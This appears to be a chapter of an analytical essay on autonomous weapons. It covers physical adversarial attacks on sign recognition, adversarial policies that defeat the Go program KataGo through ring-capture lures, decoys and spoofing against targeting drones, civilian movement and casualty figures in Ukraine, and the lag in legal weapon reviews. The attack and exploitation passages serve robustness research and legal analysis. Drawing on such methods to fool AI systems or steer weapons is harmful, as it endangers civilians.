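For about a decade, researchers have studied a subtler kind of disguise, in which a computed pattern on a real object makes recognition software misread it while a person still sees what it is. Such attacks often have high success rates in laboratories. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2025 paper from the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University, tested published attacks on the sign-reading systems in commercial cars. Some attacks fooled a particular function of a particular system every time, but most did not work on other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had suggested.

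The study attributes much of the difference to memory. Once many of these systems have recognised a sign, they keep it in memory until the car has passed it. Someone who wants to hide a sign therefore has to keep the system from recognising it during the whole approach. For the same reason, a false sign has to work only briefly.

A weapon that tracks objects in this way would similarly be harder to avoid and easier to lure. However, the study's measurements come from road signs at close range in ordinary traffic, and nobody has published comparable figures for a fielded weapon.

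### How a weak Go program beats a superhuman one

The most thorough public experiments with an opponent who studies a machine's weaknesses use the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human professional. It looks ahead before each move, and researchers measure the size of this search in "visits" to possible positions.

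In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. These attackers could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. It won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules.

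Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, enough to play well beyond human strength. More search helped KataGo only a little, as the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware.

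The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method by studying the attacker's games and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help.

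KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The attacker soon lost nearly every game, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried harder to fix the problem. They tested later versions of KataGo trained on ring positions, put another version through nine rounds of attack and retraining, and built a new Go program on a transformer, a different type of network. The table shows how often attackers won.

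| Defence | Attacks known beforehand | Newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 0% | Up to 92%; 65% at 4,096 visits |
| The same approach, May 2024 | Not given | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

These defences did make attacks harder. The 4 per cent in the third row suggests that nine rounds of retraining made KataGo hard to beat when it had time to search, although an attacker that had trained through all nine rounds still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the 65 per cent in the first row also fell to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. Defending against any one known attack took little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment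 finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training against them.

The defenders knew exactly which weakness they were fixing but could not remove it. Wu pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the new attacks on the retrained KataGo and on the transformer were still ring attacks. Amateur Go players, by contrast, learn to avoid the trick once someone explains it.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that alternates layers suited to local patterns with layers that compare distant parts of the board. The network cut the success rate of the ring attack from 70.44 per cent to 23.91 per cent. The test used 24 games from the 2022 study, so the result concerns an old attack, and new attackers have beaten every earlier defence. KataGo has since gained stronger transformer networks, according to *Transformers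 Are Here*, a post by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a freshly trained attacker. David Wu still counts circular groups among the things that Go programs struggle with, in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

### What carries over to weapons

The Go attackers had advantages that an army usually lacks. They could play against their own copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and the board behaved the same way each time. Training the ring attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days. A tank crew facing an unfamiliar drone sees only a few attacks and cannot rerun them, and a disguise that works at noon may fail at dusk.

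An enemy who captures a working drone and can run its software comes much closer to the researchers' position. If the software was adapted from a public model, studying that model may be easier. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) warn in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that developers who adapt a public model for military use change only a small part of it. An opponent can download the original and search it for weaknesses that probably survive in the weapon. The Go results partly support this concern. The ring attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of games against one other superhuman program and 3.5 per cent against another, while people who understood its strategy beat several more.

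In other respects, an autonomous weapon is harder to protect from exploitation than a Go program such as KataGo. A Go opponent can only place a stone or pass, but soldiers can use paint, nets, smoke and heaters. KataGo can also search for minutes if allowed, whereas a drone closing on a vehicle has a few seconds.

The Go experiments therefore do not measure how often an enemy will fool a weapon, but they do show that a system can be excellent on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit repeatedly with little effort. A confidence threshold would not have helped KataGo much, because its confidence was highest in the games it was about to lose. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap between ordinary strength and robustness in a card game. Agents that were closely matched against one another finished 28 points apart against a program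 trained to beat them, although this result rests on one training run for each defence.

Feldman and colleagues also worry that if every drone runs the same model, a trick that works on one should work on all of them. They recommend giving different weapons different models and rebuilding the models regularly, so that an enemy who obtains one cannot rely on what they learn from it.

### What randomness buys and what it costs

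Game theorists call the weakness of a known strategy its exploitability. Wang and colleagues define this as how much more a best-prepared opponent can get against that strategy than against perfect play. Researchers can calculate it exactly in small games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) states that exploitability is zero only at an equilibrium, where no player gains by being the only one to change strategy.

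Suppose the drone can use either of two rules. Under the heat rule it strikes anything with an engine as hot as a tank's, and under the shape rule it strikes anything with a tank's outline. The enemy has time for one countermeasure per tank, either cooling the engine or breaking up the outline. Using invented numbers, say the drone hits 10 per cent of tanks if the enemy counters the rule in use and 70 per cent if the enemy counters the other one.

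If the army always uses the heat rule and the enemy knows it, every tank crew cools its engine and the drone hits 10 per cent of the time. If the army instead tosses a coin before each flight to choose between its two rules, any countermeasure the enemy picks will be right half the time, so the drone hits ½ × 10 + ½ × 70, or 40 per cent of the time. No strategy can guarantee more, because the enemy can also choose its countermeasure by tossing a coin. The exploitability of the fixed rule is the difference between the two hit rates, 30 percentage points.

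A fixed rule also gives 40 per cent at first, if the enemy has to guess it, but the enemy can soon work it out. Suppose the enemy sends out one tank with a cooled engine and one with an altered outline, and the drone hits only the second. The probability of this result is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, under the heat rule, and 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent, under the shape rule. An enemy who began by thinking the two rules equally likely is now about 95 per cent sure that the drone looks for heat. Choosing the rule by a coin toss before each flight prevents this, because the enemy can't use one flight to predict the rule for the next.

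Randomness can also make the weapon less predictable for its user. If the drone chooses between the two rules at random in flight, the commander has to consider everything that either rule might strike. With six hot lorry engines and four excavators in the box, that means ten objects rather than six or four. If the army makes the random choice before launch and tells the commander the result, the enemy remains uncertain, but the commander can assess the flight as if the rule were fixed.

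Feldman and colleagues describe how the crew of an American ship with the Aegis combat system prepares for a deployment. A board of officers and senior enlisted crew prepares packages of settings for the system's automated modes, and the captain chooses when to activate them. A captain could choose among several approved packages at random and still know which one was running.

Two drawbacks remain. Testers have to establish an error rate for each rule, which doubles the trials. The commander also has to accept the result of the toss, which may be hard in a box full of lorries, where the commander will want the shape rule. The enemy can see the lorries too and will expect that choice, so tank crews there can alter their outlines and bring the hit rate back down to 10 per cent if the commander overrides the toss.

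The enemy might also put a lure beside a clinic, either a heater that imitates a hot engine or a dummy with a tank's outline. Suppose a lure draws a strike 60 per cent of the time if it matches the drone's firing rule, and never otherwise. The designer could respond by making the drone fire only when heat and shape both match.

| Rule for firing | Tanks hit, if the enemy hides them well | Strikes drawn by one simple lure |
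|---|---|---|
| One rule, known to the enemy | 10% | 60% |
| Coin toss before each flight | 40% | 30% |
| Heat and shape must both match | 7% | 0% |

The 7 per cent figure (0.1 × 0.7) assumes that the two checks fail independently. Choosing between the rules by coin toss protects the clinic better and hits more well-hidden tanks than using one known rule. Requiring both signals protects the clinic better still, but the drone then hits hardly any well-hidden tanks. A dummy tank with a heater inside would still draw a strike 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

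### Ruses, perfidy and shields

The law permits many of these tricks. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I allows ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Wooden rocket launchers and soldiers disguised as fir trees are both lawful ruses.

Article 37 forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting them to believe that the law protects them or requires them to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that belief. Soldiers who pretend to surrender or pose as civilians in order to open fire commit perfidy. It is unclear how this applies when only a machine is deceived. A drone has no beliefs to betray, though the deception arguably targets the people who set its rules and rely on them. Other prohibitions, such as Article 38's ban on improper use of the red cross emblem, do not depend on anyone's belief. A crew that paints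 the emblem on its tank so that drones hold fire breaks Article 38 even if nobody dies.

Article 51(7) forbids using civilians to shield military objectives, so an army may not park its tanks beside a bread queue for protection. Under Article 51(8), such a violation does not release the attacker from its own duties towards those civilians, and it must still weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage. A rule that a drone never fires near people is stricter than the law, which allows some incidental harm to civilians if it is not excessive. An army could relax the rule to discourage shielding, but someone would then have to judge before launch whether the expected harm was excessive.

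The ICRC argues that users must understand how an autonomous weapon reacts to tampering, spoofing, decoys and other enemy defenses. It compares this with guided bombs, whose users need to know how smoke screens affect laser guidance and how false signals affect satellite guidance.

The duty covers what is reasonably foreseeable, which is easier to judge for some tricks than for others. Commanders can foresee dummy tanks, which armies have used for generations. If enemy troops have already put lures beside clinics, a commander can foresee that they will do it again. A weakness like KataGo's is harder to foresee, because nobody knew about the ring trick until researchers looked for it. Since those results, it is reasonable to expect a learned target recogniser to have some exploitable weakness, even if nobody can say what it is.

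### Useless or dangerous

Defenders of operating envelopes can reply that exploitation usually makes a weapon useless rather than dangerous. A cautious drone does not fire when in doubt, so the enemy keeps its tanks and the army loses some expensive equipment.

The cases above mostly support this for avoidance and waste. None of the published accounts of Serbian dummies, wooden launchers or tyres reports that the trick itself caused a strike on civilians. But even avoidance can have side effects, because a missile that loses its target can hit something else. In April 1999 a HARM fired at a Yugoslav radar missed and hit a house on the outskirts of Sofia, in Bulgaria. Nobody died, and it is not publicly clear whether the radar had stopped transmitting.

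The reply is much weaker when the enemy steers the weapon. A drone that attacks a dummy tank in an empty field wastes a munition, but it will also attack the same dummy in a farmyard. The harm therefore depends on where the enemy puts the dummy, and a careless enemy may endanger civilians without meaning to.

There is little public evidence of adversaries deliberately steering autonomous weapons, and the nearest examples involve weapons that fly to fixed coordinates. Since 2024, Ukraine's air force has often reported that some Russian attack drones ended up over Belarus or Russia, and Ukrainian accounts attribute some of these diversions to spoofing. The reports do not show how many drones Ukraine deliberately redirected and how many got lost. An enemy has an obvious reason to turn weapons against the troops who launched them, but little reason other than propaganda to lure them onto its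 own population.

Steering is least dangerous when the firing signal is hard to fake or when nothing protected is within reach. A ship's defensive gun is fairly hard to fool because only something flying fast towards the ship will set it off. The vehicle-hunting drone is easy to fool because a vehicle's heat and outline are easy to copy, so its safety has to come mostly from the choice of box. If the drone stays inside the box and no civilians or friendly troops are there at any point in the flight, even a perfect lure can only waste a munition.

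That safety may not last if the weapon keeps failing. An army whose drones hit 7 per cent of tanks will be under pressure to make them less cautious, particularly if it is losing. In the invented game, replacing the rule that requires both signals with the coin toss raises the hit rate from 7 to 40 per cent, but also raises the chance that a single lure draws a strike on the clinic from zero to 30 per cent.

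## How civilian movement changes the conditions of an attack

An army that cannot stop an enemy from fooling its vehicle-hunting drone can still protect civilians by sending the drone only where there are none. Before launch, a commander can send a reconnaissance aircraft over the box of farmland and find nobody there, but this only establishes that the box was empty for the few minutes the aircraft was looking. The slopes and soil will be the same next week, and a forecast gives some warning of fog, but a family in a van can drive into the box as soon as the aircraft has left.

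The condition "no civilians present" can therefore be relied on only for a limited time. How long depends on how often people enter the area, which in turn depends on why civilians move around during a war.

### Why people move near a front line

Many people flee, often on official orders. The Kyiv Independent's *Every month, tens of thousands of Ukrainians flee danger* (2025) describes a community of 15,000 that was about 20 kilometres from the front in June 2025. By the end of the year the fighting had come closer and the council had told everyone to leave. Such orders rarely empty a place. In November 2025 about 1,500 people, mostly elderly or disabled, were still in the embattled cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, according to UN figures in UNN's *Almost 10 million Ukrainians have become refugees* (2025).

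Some civilians who flee later return. Europa Press' *La OIM alerta de que millones de ucranianos hacen frente el peligro* (2026) reports estimates from the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, that in October 2026 almost 3.6 million people were displaced within Ukraine and about 3.8 million had returned home after an earlier displacement. About 1.45 million of the returnees were living in frontline districts.

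Displaced people have made up about 12 per cent of Ukraine's population since 2023, but the people in that group keep changing. According to another IOM survey, reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *3.9 mln people remain displaced in Ukraine, 87% report financial hardship* (2026), about 132,000 people left their homes in the first half of 2026. That is about 22,000 a month, compared with IOM's estimate of 48,000 for November 2025.

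IOM collects these figures by telephone. For one round in late 2025, interviewers screened 40,001 randomly selected people, according to IOM's *Ukraine* (2025). The method is suited to planning aid, but it misses most of the movement that matters during a drone's twenty-minute flight. According to IOM's *Oblast Profiles* (2026), IOM counts people as returnees only if they have come home after at least two weeks away, so someone who drives back for an afternoon is not counted.

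*Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU), describes drone attacks on civilians making short trips. In October 2024, a drone injured three people who had evacuated from a village in Kharkiv region and driven back to fetch belongings. Six days earlier, a drone in the same region had hit a couple in their sixties gathering hay in their field. The bulletin also records attacks on evacuation convoys, bread lorries and vans delivering fuel.

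Some civilian movement happens at predictable times. Roads empty during a night curfew and fill again when it lifts, and farmers harvest when a crop is ripe. On 2 November 2026 Russian aircraft bombed a school in Komyshuvakha, in Zaporizhzhia region, where people had gathered for humanitarian aid. Local authorities had announced the handout and its hours the day before, on a channel with nearly 5,000 followers (Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attack on Komyshuvakha highlights devastating consequences of glide bombs* (2026)). Two weeks later the Ukrainian authorities put the dead at 72, according to UA.News' *The UN has called the strike on a school in Komyshuvas* (2026). The school held no classes, so a map that marked it as closed would have been correct but would not have shown that people were gathering there.

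Civilians also adapt to the weapons. Some frontline residents told HRMMU that they travelled under cloud, in fog or at night, hoping that drones would not see them. This puts them on the road when an autonomous weapon's camera is least able to recognise them. Bad weather may therefore lead more civilians to travel, even if a commander expects it to keep them at home.

An enemy could also move civilians by means other than the human shields discussed earlier. Around the start of November 2026, hackers sent false emergency alerts through government phone apps in Ukraine and Russia. The Ukrainian alerts included a warning of a nuclear threat, according to ETV Bharat's *Russia Bombs Aid Center And Shelter In Southern Ukraine, Killing 26* (2026). The report does not mention anyone fleeing, but a false evacuation order for one district, sent the same way, could put hundreds of cars on a road that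 was empty when the commander last checked.

### What the UN's casualty counts measure

HRMMU verified for its bulletin that short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between 24 February 2022 and 30 April 2025. Its staff visited frontline towns, interviewed survivors, witnesses, medical staff and officials, and worked out where Russian drones had filmed more than 100 videos in Kherson region.

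Civilian deaths from short-range drones rose from 226 in 2024 to 580 in 2025, according to UN figures in *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026). OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — June 2026* (2026) reports that the drones killed 89 civilians and injured 588 that month. The monthly toll from these drones reached its highest level of the war so far in July, with 111 killed and 710 injured (Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026)). In October, the latest month in these updates, they killed 68 and injured 380, according to 14ymedio's *Las víctimas civiles de la guerra en Ucrania aumentaron un 95%* (2026).

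These figures show that civilians were present, but they don't measure how autonomous weapons behave, because people piloted most of the drones and watched the target on live video. HRMMU concludes that pilots routinely attacked civilians and civilian vehicles that showed no sign of military use, in some cases apparently on purpose. It counted at least 237 drone attacks that killed or injured people in civilian cars and buses. In each attack, a civilian vehicle was moving where an army was using drones, and an autonomous weapon looking for vehicles there would have encountered it too.

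The counts are imperfect even as evidence of civilian presence. They are minimums, since HRMMU includes only cases it can verify and has little access to occupied territory. The rise since 2024 does not show that more civilians were present, because both armies were flying many more drones, whose range had grown from about 10 kilometres to about 30. Pilots' choices also affect who appears in the data. Men made up about two thirds of the casualties from drones, compared with 50 to 55 per cent of those from other weapons in Kherson region, and HRMMU suspects that some pilots assumed men were soldiers.

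Nobody has published figures for how often civilians enter a given area of a few square kilometres, which a commander would need to know. Armies could estimate this rate from their own reconnaissance video.

### How fast an empty area fills

Suppose an army estimates that civilians enter the box an average of r times an hour, and suppose the entries are random and independent. If we divide a period of t hours into n short slices, the chance of an entry in any one slice is about rt/n, so the chance of no entry in any of them is about (1 − rt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rt. The chance of at least one entry is therefore 1 − exp(−rt).

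If civilians enter the area once every two hours on average, r is 0.5 per hour. The chance of at least one entry is 8 per cent over ten minutes (rt = 0.083) and 95 per cent over six hours (rt = 3).

| Time since somebody last checked the box | One entry every 15 minutes | One entry every two hours | One entry a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 49% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 20 minutes | 74% | 15% | 1.4% |
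| 1 hour | 98% | 39% | 4% |
| 6 hours | Almost 100% | 95% | 22% |

Solving the formula for time shows how long a check stays valid. A commander who accepts a 5 per cent chance that somebody has entered since the last check can rely on it for about 0.051/r hours, where r is the average number of entries per hour. That is 46 seconds beside a road with a car every 15 minutes, six minutes with one entry every two hours, and 74 minutes with one entry a day.

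The risk that civilians have entered the target area grows from the time of the last check, not from launch. If the reconnaissance picture is forty minutes old when the drone takes off, it is an hour old by the end of a twenty-minute flight. If civilians enter the area once every two hours on average, the chance that the picture is out of date by then is 39 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if only the flight time is counted. Shortening the mission would reduce this risk, but a more recent picture may reduce it more.

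Most people who cross the 25-square-kilometre box will never be near a tank or be mistaken for one, and the drone can hold fire if it sees them. If one entry in fifty puts civilians in danger without the drone noticing, a dangerous entry happens once every hundred hours on average. The chance of at least one in six hours is then about 6 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for entries of any kind. The fraction of entries that are dangerous matters as much as the rate of entry. It depends on how well the drone recognises people and vehicles, so it rises in fog and when an enemy interferes.

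### When people move together

The formula assumes that entries are independent and that the rate is constant. Civilians in a war often break both assumptions.

If twelve cars a day enter the box separately, there is an entry every two hours on average, and the chance of at least one within six hours is 95 per cent. If the same cars travel as a single convoy, there is only one entry a day and the chance falls to 22 per cent. However, a mistake then threatens twelve cars instead of one, and the average number of cars in the box is the same in both cases. A commander who looks only at the chance of an entry will therefore underestimate the risk to the convoy.

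A changing rate is more dangerous than a steady one. A village road might normally carry one car every two hours. After an evacuation order, 300 cars leave in five hours, or one a minute. Averaged over a 30-day month that includes the evacuation, traffic is still less than one car an hour. If that rate were steady, the chance of a car entering in any ten minutes would be 14 per cent. During the evacuation it is almost certain. The monthly average is of little use to the commander because armies tend to launch drones where the fighting is heaviest, which is also where people flee.

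Civilians can return to an area as suddenly as they leave it. In January 2025, a ceasefire allowed displaced people to go back to northern Gaza, and the UN's humanitarian office estimated that more than 370,000 did so in about two days.

The calculation still works if the rate varies, as long as someone knows how it varies. The commander replaces rt with the number of entries expected in that period, which will be high on the morning of an aid delivery and low during a curfew. That requires reading the local notices, a precaution that takes little effort. Danielle Bell, the head of HRMMU, said of Komyshuvakha that Russian forces either knew about the handout or had failed to take the most basic steps to find out.

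Timetables of civilian movement don't account for how people react to the attack itself. A strike brings in ambulances, firefighters and relatives, so if a weapon may strike several times, its first strike raises the rate at which civilians arrive during the rest. HRMMU recorded at least 29 drone attacks on ambulances and first responders, including one on an ambulance on its way to people injured by artillery. Frontline residents said that attacks on medics at the site of an earlier strike were becoming more common.

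People also react by hiding. Residents told HRMMU that they listened for drones whenever they were outdoors and hoped to reach cover in time. A drone's camera would show empty streets in such a village while more people than usual were indoors and in cellars. If that camera is the only check, the condition on civilian presence can appear most clearly met when the buildings are fullest.

### When the target stops being a target

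Civilians near a tank make an attack on it more harmful, and perhaps unlawful, but the tank is still a military objective. The ICRC is also concerned about cases where the target itself loses its military status between the weapon's activation and the strike.

A bus may carry troops in the morning and commuters later, so its legal classification can change during the day. Unlike a person who picks a target and fires, the user of an autonomous weapon cannot look at the bus at the moment of the strike. The ICRC therefore wants targets limited to those whose legal classification will probably stay the same until the strike.

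Another of its examples is a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, in an area where civilians are fleeing in trucks of a similar shape. In a hypothetical case, 40 such trucks are on the road and soldiers are using 30 of them. A weapon that recognises the type perfectly and strikes one at random hits soldiers 75 per cent of the time. An evacuation order then brings out another 290 trucks carrying families. Soldiers are now in 30 of 330 trucks, so the chance of hitting them falls to 9 per cent, even though the weapon is working exactly as it did in its tests.

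The example is close to what happens in Ukraine. HRMMU's bulletin describes Ukrainian soldiers in unmarked vehicles indistinguishable from civilian ones, and Russian soldiers using civilian clothes and cars. Even so, when there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian. A weapon with a target profile for trucks instead treats every matching truck as a military target.

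The ICRC concludes that activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or does not know what else could trigger it. A person's legal status can change faster than a vehicle's, since a soldier who is wounded or surrenders gains protection within seconds. This is one reason the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

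The ICRC would let autonomous weapons target only those objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. A tank does not switch to civilian use during the day, though friendly forces may capture it. Earlier drafts of the expert group's text contained this limit, but the July 2026 version did not, and in August the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The limit would remove most of the problem with trucks, which can switch between military and civilian use, but it would not address the presence of civilians near a target.

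### The comparison with artillery and mines

Defenders of autonomous weapons can object that no commander knows for certain who is in the target area. Gunners fire at places they cannot see, and armies lay mines without knowing who will pass. The law allows for this uncertainty because the rule on proportionality concerns the civilian harm an attacker expects.

The objection is partly right for artillery. A shell fired from 20 kilometres away takes about a minute to land. If civilians reach the target at a rate of one every two hours, the chance that somebody arrives while the shell is in the air is about 0.8 per cent, and most people would call that risk unavoidable. A battery that shells a crossroads at intervals through the night, with nobody watching, is much less certain who is there. After six hours, its crew knows as little about the target area as a commander whose drone has been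 circling for six hours over an area nobody has checked. If the law tolerates the shelling, the age of the information is no reason to forbid the drone.

A large shell is deadly within about 50 metres, an area of less than a hundredth of a square kilometre, and the drone's box is about 3,000 times as large. A lorry driving through the fields a kilometre from the crossroads is reasonably safe from the guns, but the drone will fly to the lorry if it resembles a target. The gunner therefore has to estimate how many civilians are at one place, whereas the drone's commander has to estimate how many objects anywhere in the box could pass for a target.

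The comparison with a shell holds fairly well for a drone that hunts tanks over a small area with few similar vehicles, and the drone is better in one respect because it can hold fire if it sees people. The comparison fails for a drone that hunts trucks, because that drone endangers people whose vehicles look like the enemy's, wherever they drive.

Mines are the closer parallel because they also wait until something comes near. If an average of one civilian a year crosses a field, the formula gives a 63 per cent chance that someone will cross it while a mine is live if the mine stays live for one year, and a nearly 100 per cent chance if it stays live for ten. In March 2025, a mine that a drone had dropped in a residential yard in Kharkiv region killed three civilians.

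States long accepted mines, but with conditions. The weapons convention's protocol on mines applies several of its rules from the moment of laying, which the ICRC cites in support of its view that an attack begins at activation. The protocol also requires armies to fence, mark and monitor anti-personnel mines that have no self-destruct mechanism. The fencing rule requires the army to keep civilians out for as long as the mines are live, and it does not depend on the commander's estimate of how many will come. Most states later banned anti-personnel mines altogether under a 1997 treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left that treaty because they fear Russia, so acceptance of these mines is growing again in part of Europe.

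## When tactics change faster than legal reviews

A commander's knowledge of who is inside the drone's operating area goes out of date within minutes or hours. The drone's legal approval also goes out of date, though more slowly, because the enemy changes its equipment and tactics and the army modifies the drone in response. If these changes come faster than lawyers and testers can review them, the approval rests on an outdated description of the weapon or the battlefield.

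### How long an advantage lasts in Ukraine

Estimates of the pace of change in Ukraine range from days to years, partly because they measure different things. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in November 2022 that a Ukrainian quadcopter survived about three flights and a fixed-wing drone about six. Its researchers used Ukrainian general staff data from the first months of the war. These figures matter little for legal review, because replacing a lost drone with an identical one changes nothing that a lawyer approved.

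It matters how long a type of weapon works before the enemy counters it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in written testimony in March 2024 that Excalibur shells hit their targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used them, but 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russian jammers had adapted. He said a new weapon generally stays at peak effectiveness for about two weeks. The shell counts behind the Excalibur hit rates are not public, and satellite-guided shells are unusually easy to counter.

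When the British government announced an agreement to share drone technology with Ukraine in June 2025, it said the technology was evolving every six weeks on average. It did not explain how it arrived at that figure. New versions may also appear while the old ones still work, so a drone may remain useful for longer than six weeks.

Another change took about a month and is better documented. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September, based on Ukrainian air force figures compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, a London research group. Officials thought Russia had altered the missiles' final approach so that they dived or swerved at the last moment. The numbers are small, and a shortage of interceptors may explain part of the fall. If the officials were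 right, even weapons that fire only at incoming missiles can lose much of their effect within weeks, although in this case they missed rather than hitting the wrong things.

Software can change faster still. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* (West, Keene and colleagues) describes how, in mid-2022, Russian troops adopted new camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on small Ukrainian drones. Soldiers sent fresh images to volunteer engineers, who retrained the software and issued a patch within days. The article recommends a goal of issuing updates within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation.

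At the other extreme, radio jammers still cannot affect the fibre-optic drones that appeared in 2024. An advantage can last for years when the obvious countermeasure is physically impossible. Six weeks is therefore a reasonable middle value for weapons that depend on radio signals or appearance, but the evidence for it is thin.

### What a reviewer decides

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It doesn't specify who should do this or how quickly. The ICRC published a guide to such reviews in 2006, which a review of the vehicle-hunting drone could follow.

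The office buying the drone first sends the reviewers a file describing the drone and its warhead, the intended targets, and test results on accuracy, reliability and injuries. For an autonomous weapon, the file also needs the target profile, a description of the images used to train the recognition software, and the operating envelope. Without these, a lawyer cannot tell what the drone is likely to hit.

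The reviewers then decide which expected uses to assess, and need not anticipate every misuse. The expected use here might be daylight strikes on armoured vehicles on farmland that most civilians have left. That description relies on predictions about, among other things, what the enemy will drive and where civilians will be.

Next, the reviewers check whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, then test its expected use against the general bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They can approve the drone, reject it, or approve it with restrictions, which the ICRC's guide says should go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. The restrictions might keep the drone away from villages and out of dust, and writing them into those rules turns the drone's operating envelope into an order that binds the army's soldiers.

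A weapon's legal approval stands until something triggers a new review. The ICRC's guide calls for one when a modification alters the weapon's function. The separate approval by senior officials under US Directive 3000.09 has a wider trigger, which also covers large changes in the operating environment or the enemy's expected countermeasures.

States publish very little about how long their legal reviews take. Procurement schedules give some idea, since states carry out the reviews during procurement, according to an event notice from UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme as an unusually quick way to buy thousands of small drones, and allowed 18 to 24 months for it. An enemy that adapts every six weeks could do so 13 to 17 times in that period.

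Ukraine has moved faster during the war, letting many drones enter service after shortened trials. In 2025 its government opened Brave1 Market, an online shop where front-line units order drones directly from makers. The shortened procedure mainly checks that a drone works and that the army can buy it, which does not settle whether its expected use is lawful. The same UNODA notice describes research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which urges states that are speeding up procurement to build their legal obligations into the new procedures.

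### What delay does to an approval

Suppose conditions last 42 days on average, in line with the six-week estimates, and are equally likely to change on any day. The chance that they stay the same throughout a review of T days is then exp(−T/42), which is 12 per cent for a 90-day review and 79 per cent for a 10-day review.

The review times in the table are assumptions. For the average durations, two weeks is Patt's figure, six weeks is the British figure, and one year represents conditions that change slowly, such as the shape of enemy tanks.

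| Length of review | Conditions last two weeks | Conditions last six weeks | Conditions last a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 days | 49% | 79% | 97% |
| 30 days | 12% | 49% | 92% |
| 90 days | 0.2% | 12% | 78% |

In this model, a condition that still holds when the review ends lasts another 42 days on average. A 90-day review therefore yields an average of about five days of valid approval (0.12 × 42), counting the many reviews that yield none. A 10-day review yields 33 days, and a two-day review adds only seven more, so most of the gain comes from removing months of delay.

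The number of conditions matters as much as the speed of the review. If an approval depends on three independent conditions, each lasting six weeks on average, the first of them changes after two weeks on average. A 10-day review then has a 49 per cent chance of finishing in time, compared with 79 per cent if the approval depends on only one such condition. Adding conditions to make an envelope more precise also makes it expire sooner, unless the new conditions hardly ever change.

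Averages can mislead here too. Suppose 92 per cent of conditions last two weeks on average and the rest last a year. The overall average is still 42 days, but a 10-day review now finishes before the condition ends in only 53 per cent of cases. A reviewer would do better to ask which kind of condition an approval depends on than to use one average for the whole war.

All these figures may also be too pessimistic, because many changes only make the drone miss. A change matters legally if it alters what the weapon hits or how much harm it does, for example when soldiers start using civilian lorries. If only one change in five is of this kind, the relevant conditions last 210 days on average, and even a 90-day review finishes before they change in 65 per cent of cases. Nobody has measured the fraction of changes that matter legally, though it affects the result more than any other number in the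 model.

### "Significant", "substantial" or "material"

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, said that states should review any modification to an existing weapon that has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. A new paint scheme would not qualify, but a new recognition model probably would. A bigger warhead might too, because it changes the weapon's effects even if the targeting software stays the same.

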